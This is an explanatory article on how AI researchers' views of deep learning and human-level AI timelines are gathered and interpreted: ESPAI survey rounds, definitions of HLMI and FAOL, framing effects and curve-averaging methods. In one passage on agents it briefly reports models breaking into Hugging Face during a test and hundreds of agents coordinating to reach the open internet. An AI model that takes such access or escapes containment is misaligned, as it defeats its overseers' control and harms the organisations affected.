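# What AI Researchers Think Deep Learning Can and Cannot Do: Surveys, Interviews and Public Statements

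## What experts are asked about deep learning and how their views are collected

Deep learning is a way of building artificial intelligence (AI) by training artificial neural networks with many layers, rather than having programmers write rules for tasks such as recognising a face or translating a sentence. Each network is a long chain of simple calculations whose output depends on very many adjustable values, called weights or parameters. During training, a computer runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and uses calculus to find which way to move each weight to reduce the error. For a single weight w and an error L, the step is w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w, where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this many times. Researchers call the training "end to end" because all the layers adjust together, from the raw input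 to the final answer.

For more than a decade, survey organisers, interviewers, journalists and ordinary readers have asked AI researchers how far deep learning will go. Much of the argument concerns scaling, which means improving a system by adding data, computing power and parameters without changing the basic method. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) fitted curves, now known as scaling laws, to the error of language models as those inputs grew. Roughly, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by the same proportion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, counts this regularity among the inputs that have real predictive value for forecasting. But the curves describe average error in predicting text, so they don't show which new abilities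 a lower error will bring.

The central dispute is whether deep learning can reach human-level ability by scaling up or whether it needs new ideas. Researchers who favor scaling point out how much past progress came from bigger data sets and faster chips, and they expect skills such as planning to appear in larger networks without anyone programming them. Some think the field may already have all the basic insights it needs, with only engineering left to do. Their opponents mostly grant that deep learning is useful, but they think the networks lack something that more data will not supply, such as abstract concepts or the ability to learn from a few examples. They also suspect that the easy successes came first. Part of the disagreement is about cost, since a researcher can believe that present methods would work given as much computation as biological evolution used, but that nobody will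 ever be able to afford it.

Neither camp has to believe that AI progress will stop at exactly the human level. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the step from human-level AI to artificial superintelligence, concludes with low confidence that progress is more likely to stop short of human level or continue fairly smoothly past it than to stop at that level.

### What counts as human level

Most forecasts give a date for "human level" AI, which can't be interpreted without the definition used in the question. The longest series of such forecasts is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its main target is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), respondents were told that HLMI arrives "when unaided machines can accomplish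 every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They were asked to leave out work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

Other respondents in the same survey answered a question about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which unaided machines can carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast of 2023 gave HLMI an even chance by 2047 but FAOL an even chance only by 2116, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that could do every task ought to be able to do every job. In the 2024 round the dates were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the same pattern in the 2016 survey. A single date quoted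 as "when experts expect AI to match people" therefore reflects only one of two answers that lie more than half a century apart.

Surveys also define the abbreviation HLMI differently. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who questioned 170 people in 2012 and 2013, used it for machines able to do most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". This sets a much lower bar, since it covers most professions rather than every task, compares machines with a typical worker rather than all workers, and has no condition about cost. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that gave new respondents one definition of HLMI and kept the 2016 wording for people who had answered before. For this reason, AI Impacts regards much of that survey's data as not directly comparable with its own rounds.

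Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an even looser term for AI with some kind of broad, human-level ability. Sarma and colleagues collect eight definitions from the forecasting literature and from industry. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Another definition draws on psychology to score systems on ten areas of human cognition. On this measure, the language model GPT-4 scores 27% and its successor, GPT-5, scores 57%. A third requires systems to set and pursue their own goals. "Transformative AI" is the furthest of these definitions from a test of a machine, since it requires a change to the economy or society as large as the Industrial Revolution.

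Two results from 2026 show how much such definitions can affect the answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI means a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought it 80% likely that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if they do, expected them to agree in 2050. In October the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones outside its training, at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report of the poll,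 says that 22.3% of them thought it already exists. The definitions probably explain much of the gap between the two results, but not all of it, because the samples also differ and the institute closed its questionnaire in May, before OpenAI released the model Astra, which the company's president hinted might open the age of AGI, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article.

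Definitions also differ in what stage a technology must reach. For the individual tasks in the 2023 ESPAI, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system within a year if it chose to. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three later stages: a system with the ability exists somewhere, companies deploy it in widely used products, and it has visible effects on productivity or employment. Productivity gains across manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be right.

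### What "deep learning" covered when experts were asked

Deep learning systems also changed. Around 2012, the typical success was an image classifier, a network that takes a photograph and outputs a label such as "leopard". Researchers who answered the first ESPAI round in 2016 could base their answers on classifiers, speech recognition, machine translation and game-playing programs.

In 2017 a group mainly at Google published the transformer, a network design that weighs the other words in a passage by learned relevance when processing each word. Transformers handle the words of a training text in parallel, which suits modern chips and made much larger networks practical, including large language models. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was trained only to predict the next piece of text, but it could translate or answer questions after a few examples in its instructions. ChatGPT and GPT-4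 both came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI, and the forecast date for HLMI was thirteen years earlier in the second of these rounds.

In 2024, developers began training models to reason. The models work through problems whose answers a computer can check, and training reinforces the methods that lead to correct answers. These models write out long intermediate steps before answering, so they can use more computing power on harder questions. OpenAI released the first widely known example, o1, in September 2024, three months before AI Impacts surveyed researchers for the fourth time. AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026.

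By then the leading systems were agents, models that developers connect to tools such as a web browser or a code editor and leave to work for long stretches. Sarma and colleagues cite a December 2025 estimate by the testing organisation METR that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and later reports described hundreds of agents coordinating to reach the open internet.

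The network at the centre of an agent is deep learning, but the browser, the stored notes and the software that runs many copies at once are ordinary programs. A person who said in 2016 that deep learning would never plan may have meant a network alone, so whether a 2026 agent refutes that claim depends on whether the added software counts as part of deep learning.

### How opinion becomes evidence

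Researchers' views reach the public in six main ways. Some use elicitation, a set procedure for getting people to state what they believe, while in others experts speak publicly or sign statements.

| Route | What it yields | Are the experts named? | Who chooses them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author survey | Mostly numbers | No | Organisers, by a rule such as recent publication |
| Scored panel | Numbers, with some written reasons | Usually only group results appear | Organisers, who keep the same members over time |
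| Research interview | Reasons | Usually not | The interviewer |
| Open question session | Reasons | Yes | The host, or the experts themselves |
| Public argument | Reasons, now and then a number | Yes | The speakers, editors and event organisers |
| Joint statement | Agreement with one text | Yes, as a rule | The drafters who circulate it |

To build its contact list for the 2023 ESPAI, AI Impacts took everyone who had published in 2022 at five large AI conferences or in one journal, and found working contact details for 20,066 people, 92% of the total. Those who answered a question about timing gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The organisers fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The averaged curve for HLMI crosses 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. A headline that gives only the 2047 figure leaves out most of what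 respondents said about their uncertainty.

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research and may have no particular skill at forecasting. A panel whose forecasts are scored addresses this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute puts new questions every month to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), made up of AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers. It compares their answers with those of the general public and of superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments. Some of the questions concern the near future, so the answers can be checked against what happens.

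Interviewers can ask experts why they expect one thing and not another, which is hard to learn from numerical answers. An interviewer typically works from a short list of core questions, lets the expert talk for half an hour or more, and afterwards searches the notes for recurring themes. Interviewers usually pick people for variety, so the number who share a view says very little about how common it is among experts in general.

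In an open question session, often called an AMA ("Ask Me Anything"), the public asks the questions and the expert decides which to answer and at what length. In debates, essays and social media posts, the speaker also chooses the topic. These statements sometimes include probabilities. In September 2026, for example, the head of an Anthropic safety team publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. But nobody had asked a list of colleagues the same question, so such figures cannot be averaged.

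Two widely signed letters on AI safety in 2023 had a large public effect. Joint statements like these show how many people will sign a given text, but they reveal less about what each signatory thinks. Long collective reports are an even weaker guide to individual views. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, of any individual in the writing or advisory groups, or of the governments that supported it.

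### Fidelity, accuracy and representativeness

Evidence of this kind can go wrong in three ways. One is poor fidelity, when a report doesn't closely match what the expert said or the survey asked. The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues makes a small error of this kind. It describes the 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL as if Grace and colleagues had asked about "most human professions", which is Müller and Bostrom's wording, although the review gives the right definition elsewhere. (Language models drafted most of the text and the human authors checked it.) The first version of the LEAP report made a subtler error. LEAP's organisers had asked panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid progress, and the average expert's answer was 23%. The report gave this as the probability of the scenario itself. According to a comment under *Introducing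 LEAP*, the institute restored the original wording after readers objected. The two are different because an expert could expect 23% of the panel to pick the rapid scenario and still be certain that those panelists will be wrong.

Accuracy is how closely a claim matches what later happened, so even a perfectly faithful report can convey an inaccurate forecast. Nobody can yet score a forecast date in the 2040s, so testing has to start with nearer milestones. In one LEAP question, experts forecast the longest software task, measured in human working time, that an AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. Their median answer was 3.4 hours, and a model passed three hours while the survey was still open. Claims about limits are harder to check, because a claim such as "cannot reason" doesn't specify a test that would settle it.

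The people whose views are collected may not be representative of the field. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that only 29 of the 170 people who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey came from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI, and that specialists in general intelligence were the keenest to reply. About 10% of the people invited to the 2024 ESPAI replied. The researchers who ran it suspect that it also under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues that supplied the names. Those researchers might well have answered differently. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of staff at their own company, Anthropic, expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of US adults. This may be because staff know more about coming models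 or because they chose to work at a company whose business depends on those models, and the two percentages don't show how much each explanation contributes.

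## Surveys of published AI researchers on when machines will match people

Surveys about human-level machines are older than deep learning. In 1973 the British computer scientist Donald Michie published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. He asked how many years it would take for a computer to show intelligence at the level of an adult human, and gave them a few round numbers to choose from. Very few expected it within ten years. The rest split fairly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years.

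Forty years later Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both philosophers, asked for probabilities as well as dates. Each respondent named the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI, by Müller and Bostrom's less demanding definition, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. The two sent their questions to 549 people in four groups.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Median year for a 50% chance |
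|---|---|---|---|
| People at a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 2048 |
| People at two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 2050 |

Müller and Bostrom summed up the result as a 50% chance that machines will match people by about 2040 to 2050. The median of the 170 answers was 2040, the same as the median for the conferences on general intelligence, which supplied more than two-fifths of the replies. People who attend such conferences presumably think the goal is within reach, so the early end of the range depends a good deal on who was in the sample. The mean was 2081 because a minority named very distant years.

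### How the Expert Survey on Progress in AI works

The two philosophers chose groups that they could reach or that had an interest in the question. ESPAI instead follows a rule, inviting people who have recently published papers. In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts wrote to people who had published at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) or the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). For 2023, it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

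This rule prevents the organisers from favoring people whose opinions they already know. But it sets a fairly low bar for expertise, since anyone who co-wrote one accepted paper in the previous year qualifies. Grace and colleagues report that the median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years.

The invitation describes the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the vagueness is deliberate, because people with strong views on the dangers of AI might otherwise be more likely to answer or to refuse. In 2023 her team tested the effect of payment by offering 5% of the people on the list $50, or an equal donation to charity, and offering another 5% nothing. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the group first offered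 nothing. The team had collected 20,066 addresses, of which 1,607 did not work, and received 2,778 responses from the remaining 18,459.

The survey takes about 15 minutes, which is much too short to answer every question, so the software assigns questions at random, and most go to between 5% and 50% of respondents. In 2023 the HLMI forecast was based on answers from 1,714 people and the FAOL forecast on answers from 774. Each person also received four tasks from a list of 39, which produced roughly 250 estimates per task. Because the assignment is random, the group behind each figure should resemble the whole sample, but a headline such as "2,778 researchers predict" overstates how many people gave any one date.

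Questions about dates come in two forms. Half of the respondents state how many years it will take until HLMI has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The other half state the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. (For the other milestones the last period is 50 years. The 40 was a mistake in an early round, and AI Impacts has kept it so that the answers stay comparable.)

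Suppose that someone answers 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 years and 90% in 60 years. The organisers fit a gamma distribution to these three points. For respondent i the curve has the form

F_i(t) = γ(k_i, t/θ_i) / Γ(k_i)

where t is the number of years after the survey, Γ and γ are the complete and the (lower) incomplete gamma function, k_i sets the shape of the curve and θ_i stretches it in time. It starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%. With two adjustable numbers for three points, the fit is usually only approximate. The combined forecast is the plain average of the individual curves,

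F(t) = (1/n) × Σ F_i(t)

and the published "50% date" is the year in which this average reaches one half. It is therefore not the date that the median respondent gave, and the two can differ considerably.

Before fitting the curves, the organisers remove answers that make no sense, such as a probability that falls over time. In 2023, Grace and colleagues removed 555 such answers out of 17,793. They kept answers of "never" and entered them as 100 million years, so people who doubt that machines will ever match humans still count in the average.

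### Four rounds of dates

AI Impacts has kept the questions almost unchanged since 2016, which makes ESPAI the best record of how opinion among AI researchers has moved.

| Round | Whom AI Impacts invited | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | A random half of NeurIPS and ICML authors | 738 | 17% | 2060 (at first 2059) | 2164 |
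| 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | Authors at the same six venues | 1,580 (of 2,052 replies) | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The two figures for 2022 come from the same answers. AI Impacts first published 2059, then got 2060 after changing its code and cleaning the data slightly differently, according to a footnote by Grace and colleagues. The 2059 figure still appears in the press.

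For the 2024 survey, the number of people analysed comes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the dates and response rate in the table come from Portfolio. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and removed those from people it had invited by mistake. It calls the 2024 round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which seems to conflict with its count of 2,778 respondents for the year before.

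Between 2016 and 2022, researchers' combined forecast of when there would be an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by only one year, staying at about 2060, although the transformer and GPT-3 both appeared in that period. The forecast then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023, and another five by the end of 2024. Measured from each survey, the time until an even chance of HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024.

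*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports a 2019 survey of researchers who had published at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences. Of the 2,652 people contacted, 524 took part. The newly recruited respondents put a 50% chance on human-level machine intelligence by 2060. The survey defined this as machines doing better than the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, which is easier to meet than ESPAI's definition. The forecast date was almost the same as ESPAI's, although an easier definition would be expected to give an earlier one.

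Among the people who had answered in 2016 and saw the original wording again, the combined 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was small and the change was not statistically significant, so we can't conclude from it that researchers had become more pessimistic. But neither half of the survey showed any sign of the jump that followed in 2023.

The earlier date in the 2023 survey reflected a real change in researchers' opinions. Grace and colleagues checked whether a different mix of respondents could explain it, since the 2023 sample drew on four new venues. The 58% of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Among people who received the version of the question with fixed probabilities, a statistical test put the probability of so large a difference arising by chance at about 1 in 10,000.

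ChatGPT and GPT-4 are the likely causes, although the survey did not ask anyone why their forecast had changed. If one year of news can move the combined date by 13 years, researchers probably did not hold their earlier opinion very firmly. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when machines might become smarter than people.

The forecast date for a 10% chance of HLMI moved much less, from 2029 to 2027. Most of the change came from researchers dropping distant dates, while the group who thought HLMI might be only a few years off grew far less.

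The date for FAOL has changed less steadily. It moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier, then another 18 years earlier. In 2023 the 10% date was still later than in 2016, while the 50% date was earlier. Swings this large in a forecast about the next century are hard to interpret as evidence about AI. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to consider four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then name one that would be among the last to be automated. The wording and order of these questions may explain part of the gap between FAOL and HLMI.

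Grace and colleagues sorted the jobs that respondents thought would take longest to automate. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, ahead of science, health care and management. AI researchers often named work much like their own. They may know best how much of it is hard to automate, or they may just see the difficulties of their own job more clearly than those of a nurse's job or a plumber's. But the combined forecast for "AI researcher" was earlier in 2023 than in 2016, while the forecasts for the other three jobs were later.

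AI Impacts also estimates a date by asking researchers how much of the distance to human level their own area has covered since they began working in it. This doesn't require anyone to imagine human-level AI arriving in a particular year. If a person has spent T years in the area and thinks it has covered a fraction f of the distance, the remaining time at the same pace is T × (1 − f)/f. For someone who has worked for five years and thinks a fifth of the distance is covered, the estimate is 20 more years. The median result in 2023 was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years from the direct question about HLMI and much shorter than the 93 years for FAOL.

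This calculation assumes a constant pace, though most respondents believe progress is speeding up. In 2023, 60% said their area had moved faster in the second half of their time in it, against 17% who said the first half. But reaching human level in one area requires less than reaching it in everything, so the 19 years may be too short a forecast for HLMI.

Forecasts from outside the survey also fall closer to the HLMI date. Grace and colleagues compare their results with forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting website, and Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters. The median Metaculus date for general AI was 2039 when checked in 2023 and 2031 when checked in 2025, while Samotsvety gave 2043. Forecasts built on explicit models vary far more. One that uses biology to estimate the computing power needed has a median of 2052, and others give dates after 2100. The agreement among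 the judgment-based forecasts is weaker evidence than it appears, because definitions differ across all these forecasts and forecasters read one another's work.

The dates don't show which methods researchers expect to succeed. The HLMI question is about "unaided machines", so someone who expects scaled-up language models to reach HLMI in 2047 gives the same answer as someone who expects an entirely new approach to reach it that year. One question from 2023 bears a little more directly on the dispute over scaling. Respondents estimated how much slower AI progress would have been if only half as much of some input had been available over the past decade. They thought progress would have suffered most from a slower fall in the cost of computing, and least from a reduction in researchers' effort or in algorithmic progress.

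The estimates for the five inputs were fairly close together, and Grace and colleagues read them as evidence against the idea that cheap computing dominates, although the ranking fits the view that scale explains most of what deep learning has achieved. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some people misunderstood the question, because so many answered 0% or 100%.

### Forecasts for single tasks

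The 39 tasks in the 2023 round are closer to what researchers work on. Several test abilities that critics of deep learning say it lacks, above all learning from little data. Respondents estimated when AI would recognise an animal such as a platypus in nature photographs after seeing a single labelled picture, and when it would beat the best players of the board game Go after training on only as many games as they have played. According to the survey, the champion Lee Sedol had played perhaps 50,000 games in his life, and the program AlphaGo perhaps a hundred million against itself. A third task was for AI to play old Atari video games better than human beginners after 20 minutes of practice.

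The combined forecast gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Respondents thought AI would probably be able to build a payment website from scratch, write a song that passes for a new one by a famous musician, and download and fine-tune a language model without help by 2028. Grace and colleagues list the six tasks that respondents expected to take longer.

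| Task | Years until a 50% chance, from 2023 |
|---|---|
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world after spending time in it | 12 |
| Replicate a high-quality machine learning paper | 12 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 17 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine learning paper | 19 |
| Prove new theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 22 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 27 |

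Five of the six tasks are research, and only the wiring requires physical work. The last row is hard to reconcile with the HLMI forecast. According to the survey's combined answers, machines will probably do every task better than people within 24 years but will need 27 years to solve a famous open problem. Both forecasts could be right, since a machine could outdo every living mathematician and still fail at a problem nobody has solved. But the numbers probably differ because different people answered the two questions, and because asking about one very hard problem makes people think of the obstacles more than asking about "every task" does.

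Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast for HLMI, which covers every task, moved 13 years earlier. Forecasts for the 32 individual tasks included in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Part of the difference is arithmetic, since a forecast of eight years can't shorten by 13, but that doesn't explain why some forecasts moved later.

The comparison with 2016 is even odder. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about that year, 15 had a later date in 2023 and only three an earlier one, although the date for HLMI was 14 years earlier. Taken at face value, this means researchers expected HLMI sooner than they had in 2016, even though they expected most of the tasks it includes to come later.

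The way the surveys ask for forecasts could explain some of the later dates. People answer in years from the day of the survey, so respondents in 2023 could not give an earlier date for a task that AI had mastered in 2020. AI Impacts kept all the old tasks in the list, whether or not it thought that AI could already do them. If people answer "about five years" in one survey and give the same answer seven years on, the predicted date is also seven years later. The later dates are therefore weak evidence that researchers were disappointed with deep learning, and they do not show whether particular tasks arrived on time.

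### How far apart the researchers are

Researchers disagree widely about when machines will match people, which a combined date can hide. When Grace and colleagues drew a random selection of individual curves beside the average, the curves spread over the whole chart, which runs from the 2020s to 2100 for HLMI. The statistical margin around the average was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because the larger sample made the average more precise, not because respondents had come closer to agreeing.

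The averaged curve combines each respondent's own uncertainty with disagreement between respondents. If half of them were certain that HLMI would arrive in the 2030s and the other half were certain that it would arrive in the 2080s, the average would reach 50% around 2040 and then hardly rise for four decades, even though no individual was in doubt. The average could have the same 50% date if everyone were equally unsure. In the real survey, people give wide ranges of their own and also differ from one another.

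Some of the difference is geographic. In the 2023 survey, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than those from all other regions combined. They also gave earlier dates than graduates of North American universities in 2016 and 2022. Nobody has established why. Because of this gap, the combined date depends partly on how many people from each region reply, and in 2023 those with Asian degrees were somewhat less likely than average to do so.

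Researchers also disagree about what would follow HLMI. In 2023, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would become vastly better than people in all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance that it would within 30 years. The 30-year figure was 50% in 2016. The median respondent therefore thinks it quite possible that machines would be better than people at everything for a long time without being vastly better.

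Grace and colleagues treat the wide spread of answers as evidence against their respondents' accuracy, because when answers differ this much, only a few can be close to the truth. They add that averaging many poor guesses has proved fairly accurate in other fields. Averaging works when the errors are mostly independent and cancel out. But AI researchers read the same papers and saw the same chatbots appear in the same year, and the 13-year jump suggests that their errors could easily all be in the same direction.

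The respondents seem only partly aware of how much they differ. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10% said "a lot", 46% said "a moderate amount" and 44% said "not much".

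## How question wording, response rates and averaging change survey results

Some of the spread in researchers' forecasts comes from the questionnaire. AI Impacts can measure part of this because its software randomly assigns respondents different wordings of the same question. Two large random groups should hold much the same opinions, so a big difference between their answers is almost certainly a framing effect, caused by how the organisers asked. In 2023, one change in the question's format moved the forecast date for human-level machines by 17 years, and asking about occupations instead of tasks moved it by 69 years.

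### Naming a year or giving a probability

ESPAI's two question formats produce very different dates. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, respondents asked to name years for fixed probabilities gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2040, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed periods gave it an even chance by 2057. AI Impacts used each format for half the sample and combined the answers to get the published date of 2047, which would have been different if everyone had been asked in the same format.

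This gap is already present in the raw answers, before the organisers fit curves to them. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Tom Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data that AI Impacts published, lists those answers. Among people who named years, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI and 20 years for a 50% chance. Among people who gave probabilities, the median answers were 10% within 10 years and 50% within 40 years, twice as far away in both cases.

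The effect also appears in questions about single jobs. When respondents were asked for the chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's work by 2043, the median answer was 50%. When they were asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier, so the median forecast from the first format falls near the late end of the answers in the second.

Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022 but don't offer a cause. Respondents may be inferring from the question format what kind of answer is expected. Someone who has to name a year for a 90% chance of HLMI will probably choose a round number that isn't absurdly far off (the median was 50 years), and their year for a 50% chance then has to be earlier. If the question instead asks for the probability of HLMI in 10, 20 and 40 years, they can enter a modest number each time without saying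 when HLMI becomes likely.

This has little effect on comparisons between rounds, because AI Impacts divides the sample the same way each time. Even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. The shift towards earlier dates is therefore much better established than any particular date.

### Every task or every occupation

The 69-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates is harder to interpret because the two questions differ in several ways. The gap has appeared in every round, and after the latest one the organisers were still unsure why it is so large, according to Portfolio. Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations, which have different implications for how much the dates can be trusted.

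If both questions describe the same event, the gap between 2047 and 2116 comes entirely from how the questions were framed. Researchers would then have no settled opinion about when machines will match people, and neither year could be treated as the field's forecast.

Respondents may instead see a real difference between tasks and occupations. A machine might manage each part of a nurse's work separately but fail to combine them over a whole shift. Both dates could then be sincere, and the gap between them would reflect how hard researchers think it is to combine tasks. But this explanation fits poorly with the definition of HLMI, which covers every task, presumably including deciding what to do next on a hospital ward.

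Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so some of the FAOL forecasts may allow for war or collapse stopping research. The combined FAOL curve reaches 20% in 2051, when the HLMI curve is a little above 50%. For the missing instruction alone to explain this difference, respondents would have to expect, on average, a roughly 60% chance of such a disruption within 28 years. Few researchers can be that pessimistic, so the missing instruction probably accounts for only a small part of the gap.

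The order of the questions may matter more. Thinking about particular jobs first could lead respondents to answer the FAOL question more carefully than the HLMI question, or it could make them focus on the most difficult case. AI Impacts could measure the effect of order by asking a random half of respondents the same job questions before the HLMI question, although this would not show which date is more accurate.

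The 50% date for FAOL, 2116, also obscures a sharp division among respondents. When Adamczewski plotted the chances of FAOL by 2080 and 2100 from respondents' curves, he found one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. Respondents in the first cluster think full automation almost certainly won't be possible by the end of the century, while those in the second think it almost certainly will.

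### How averaging produces a date

A small invented example shows what happens when AI Impacts averages its respondents' gamma curves. Suppose that three researchers see an even chance of HLMI in 10, 15 and 200 years, and that each one's curve is a gamma distribution with shape 1, which is an exponential curve. For a person whose 50% date is m years away, the chance of HLMI within t years is

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

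The average of the three curves crosses 50% after about 22 years.

| Researcher | Own 50% date | Chance of HLMI within 22 years |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 years | 78% |
| B | 15 years | 64% |
| C | 200 years | 7% |
| Average of the curves | about 22 years | 50% |

The median of the three dates is 15 years and the mean is 75, so the same three opinions could produce a headline figure of 15, 22 or 75 years. None of the three researchers answered 22 years.

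Averaging the curves limits the influence of extreme answers on the 50% date. If C said "never" and the organisers entered 100 million years, as they do in the real survey, the averaged curve would cross 50% after about 25 years instead of 22, while the mean of the three dates would jump to 33 million years. In the ESPAI data, according to Adamczewski, the people who named a year for a 50% chance of FAOL gave a median answer of 70 years and a mean of about 784,000.

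Doubters have far more influence at the upper end of the curve. In the example, A and B are practically certain of HLMI after a century or so, but the average can't reach 90% until C's curve reaches 70%, which takes almost 350 years. B's curve reaches 90% in only 50 years. In the 2023 survey, the combined FAOL curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because it includes a minority who gave very distant dates or answered "never".

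A plain average of probabilities also treats very small chances as nearly the same, even when they differ tenfold. In Adamczewski's example, averaging 10% with 1% gives 5.5%, and averaging 10% with 0.1% gives 5.05%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which would give 3.2% and 1.0%. But that method fails on the ESPAI data because many of the fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100% in any given year, and one such value determines the result.

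Adamczewski tried different limits on extreme answers and found that the plain average behaves roughly as if nobody could be less than 10% or more than 90% sure. This restriction is strange in a survey that asks people for their 10% and 90% dates, but it protects the result from overconfident respondents, and nobody knows how many of the extreme answers should be taken literally.

### The 2024 reanalysis

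Adamczewski also tested how closely the gamma curves match the three points each person gave. The fit is extremely poor for more than 15% of the answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduces the chance of failure from one in ten to one in 5,000.

The gamma distributions distort individual forecasts partly because of how the organisers measured error. They minimised the squared difference between the stated and fitted probabilities, which treats moving from 90% to 99.98% as no larger an error than moving from 50% to 60%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with a more flexible curve that passes through all three points. This corrected the individual forecasts but hardly changed the combined one, so the use of gamma distributions is not a serious reason to doubt the published dates.

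Two other changes had larger effects. He took the median of the curves in each year instead of the mean, and he merged the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight.

| Forecast from the 2023 data | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

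Most of the shift from 2047 to 2073 comes from merging the two questions, since his method gives much the same 50% dates as the original when it treats them separately. Using the median instead of the mean mainly affects the ends of the curve. A few people who expect machines to match us very soon raise the mean in the early years, and a few who doubt it will ever happen lower it in later years. The median ignores how extreme their answers are, which is why the merged forecast's 80% date is not in the distant future.

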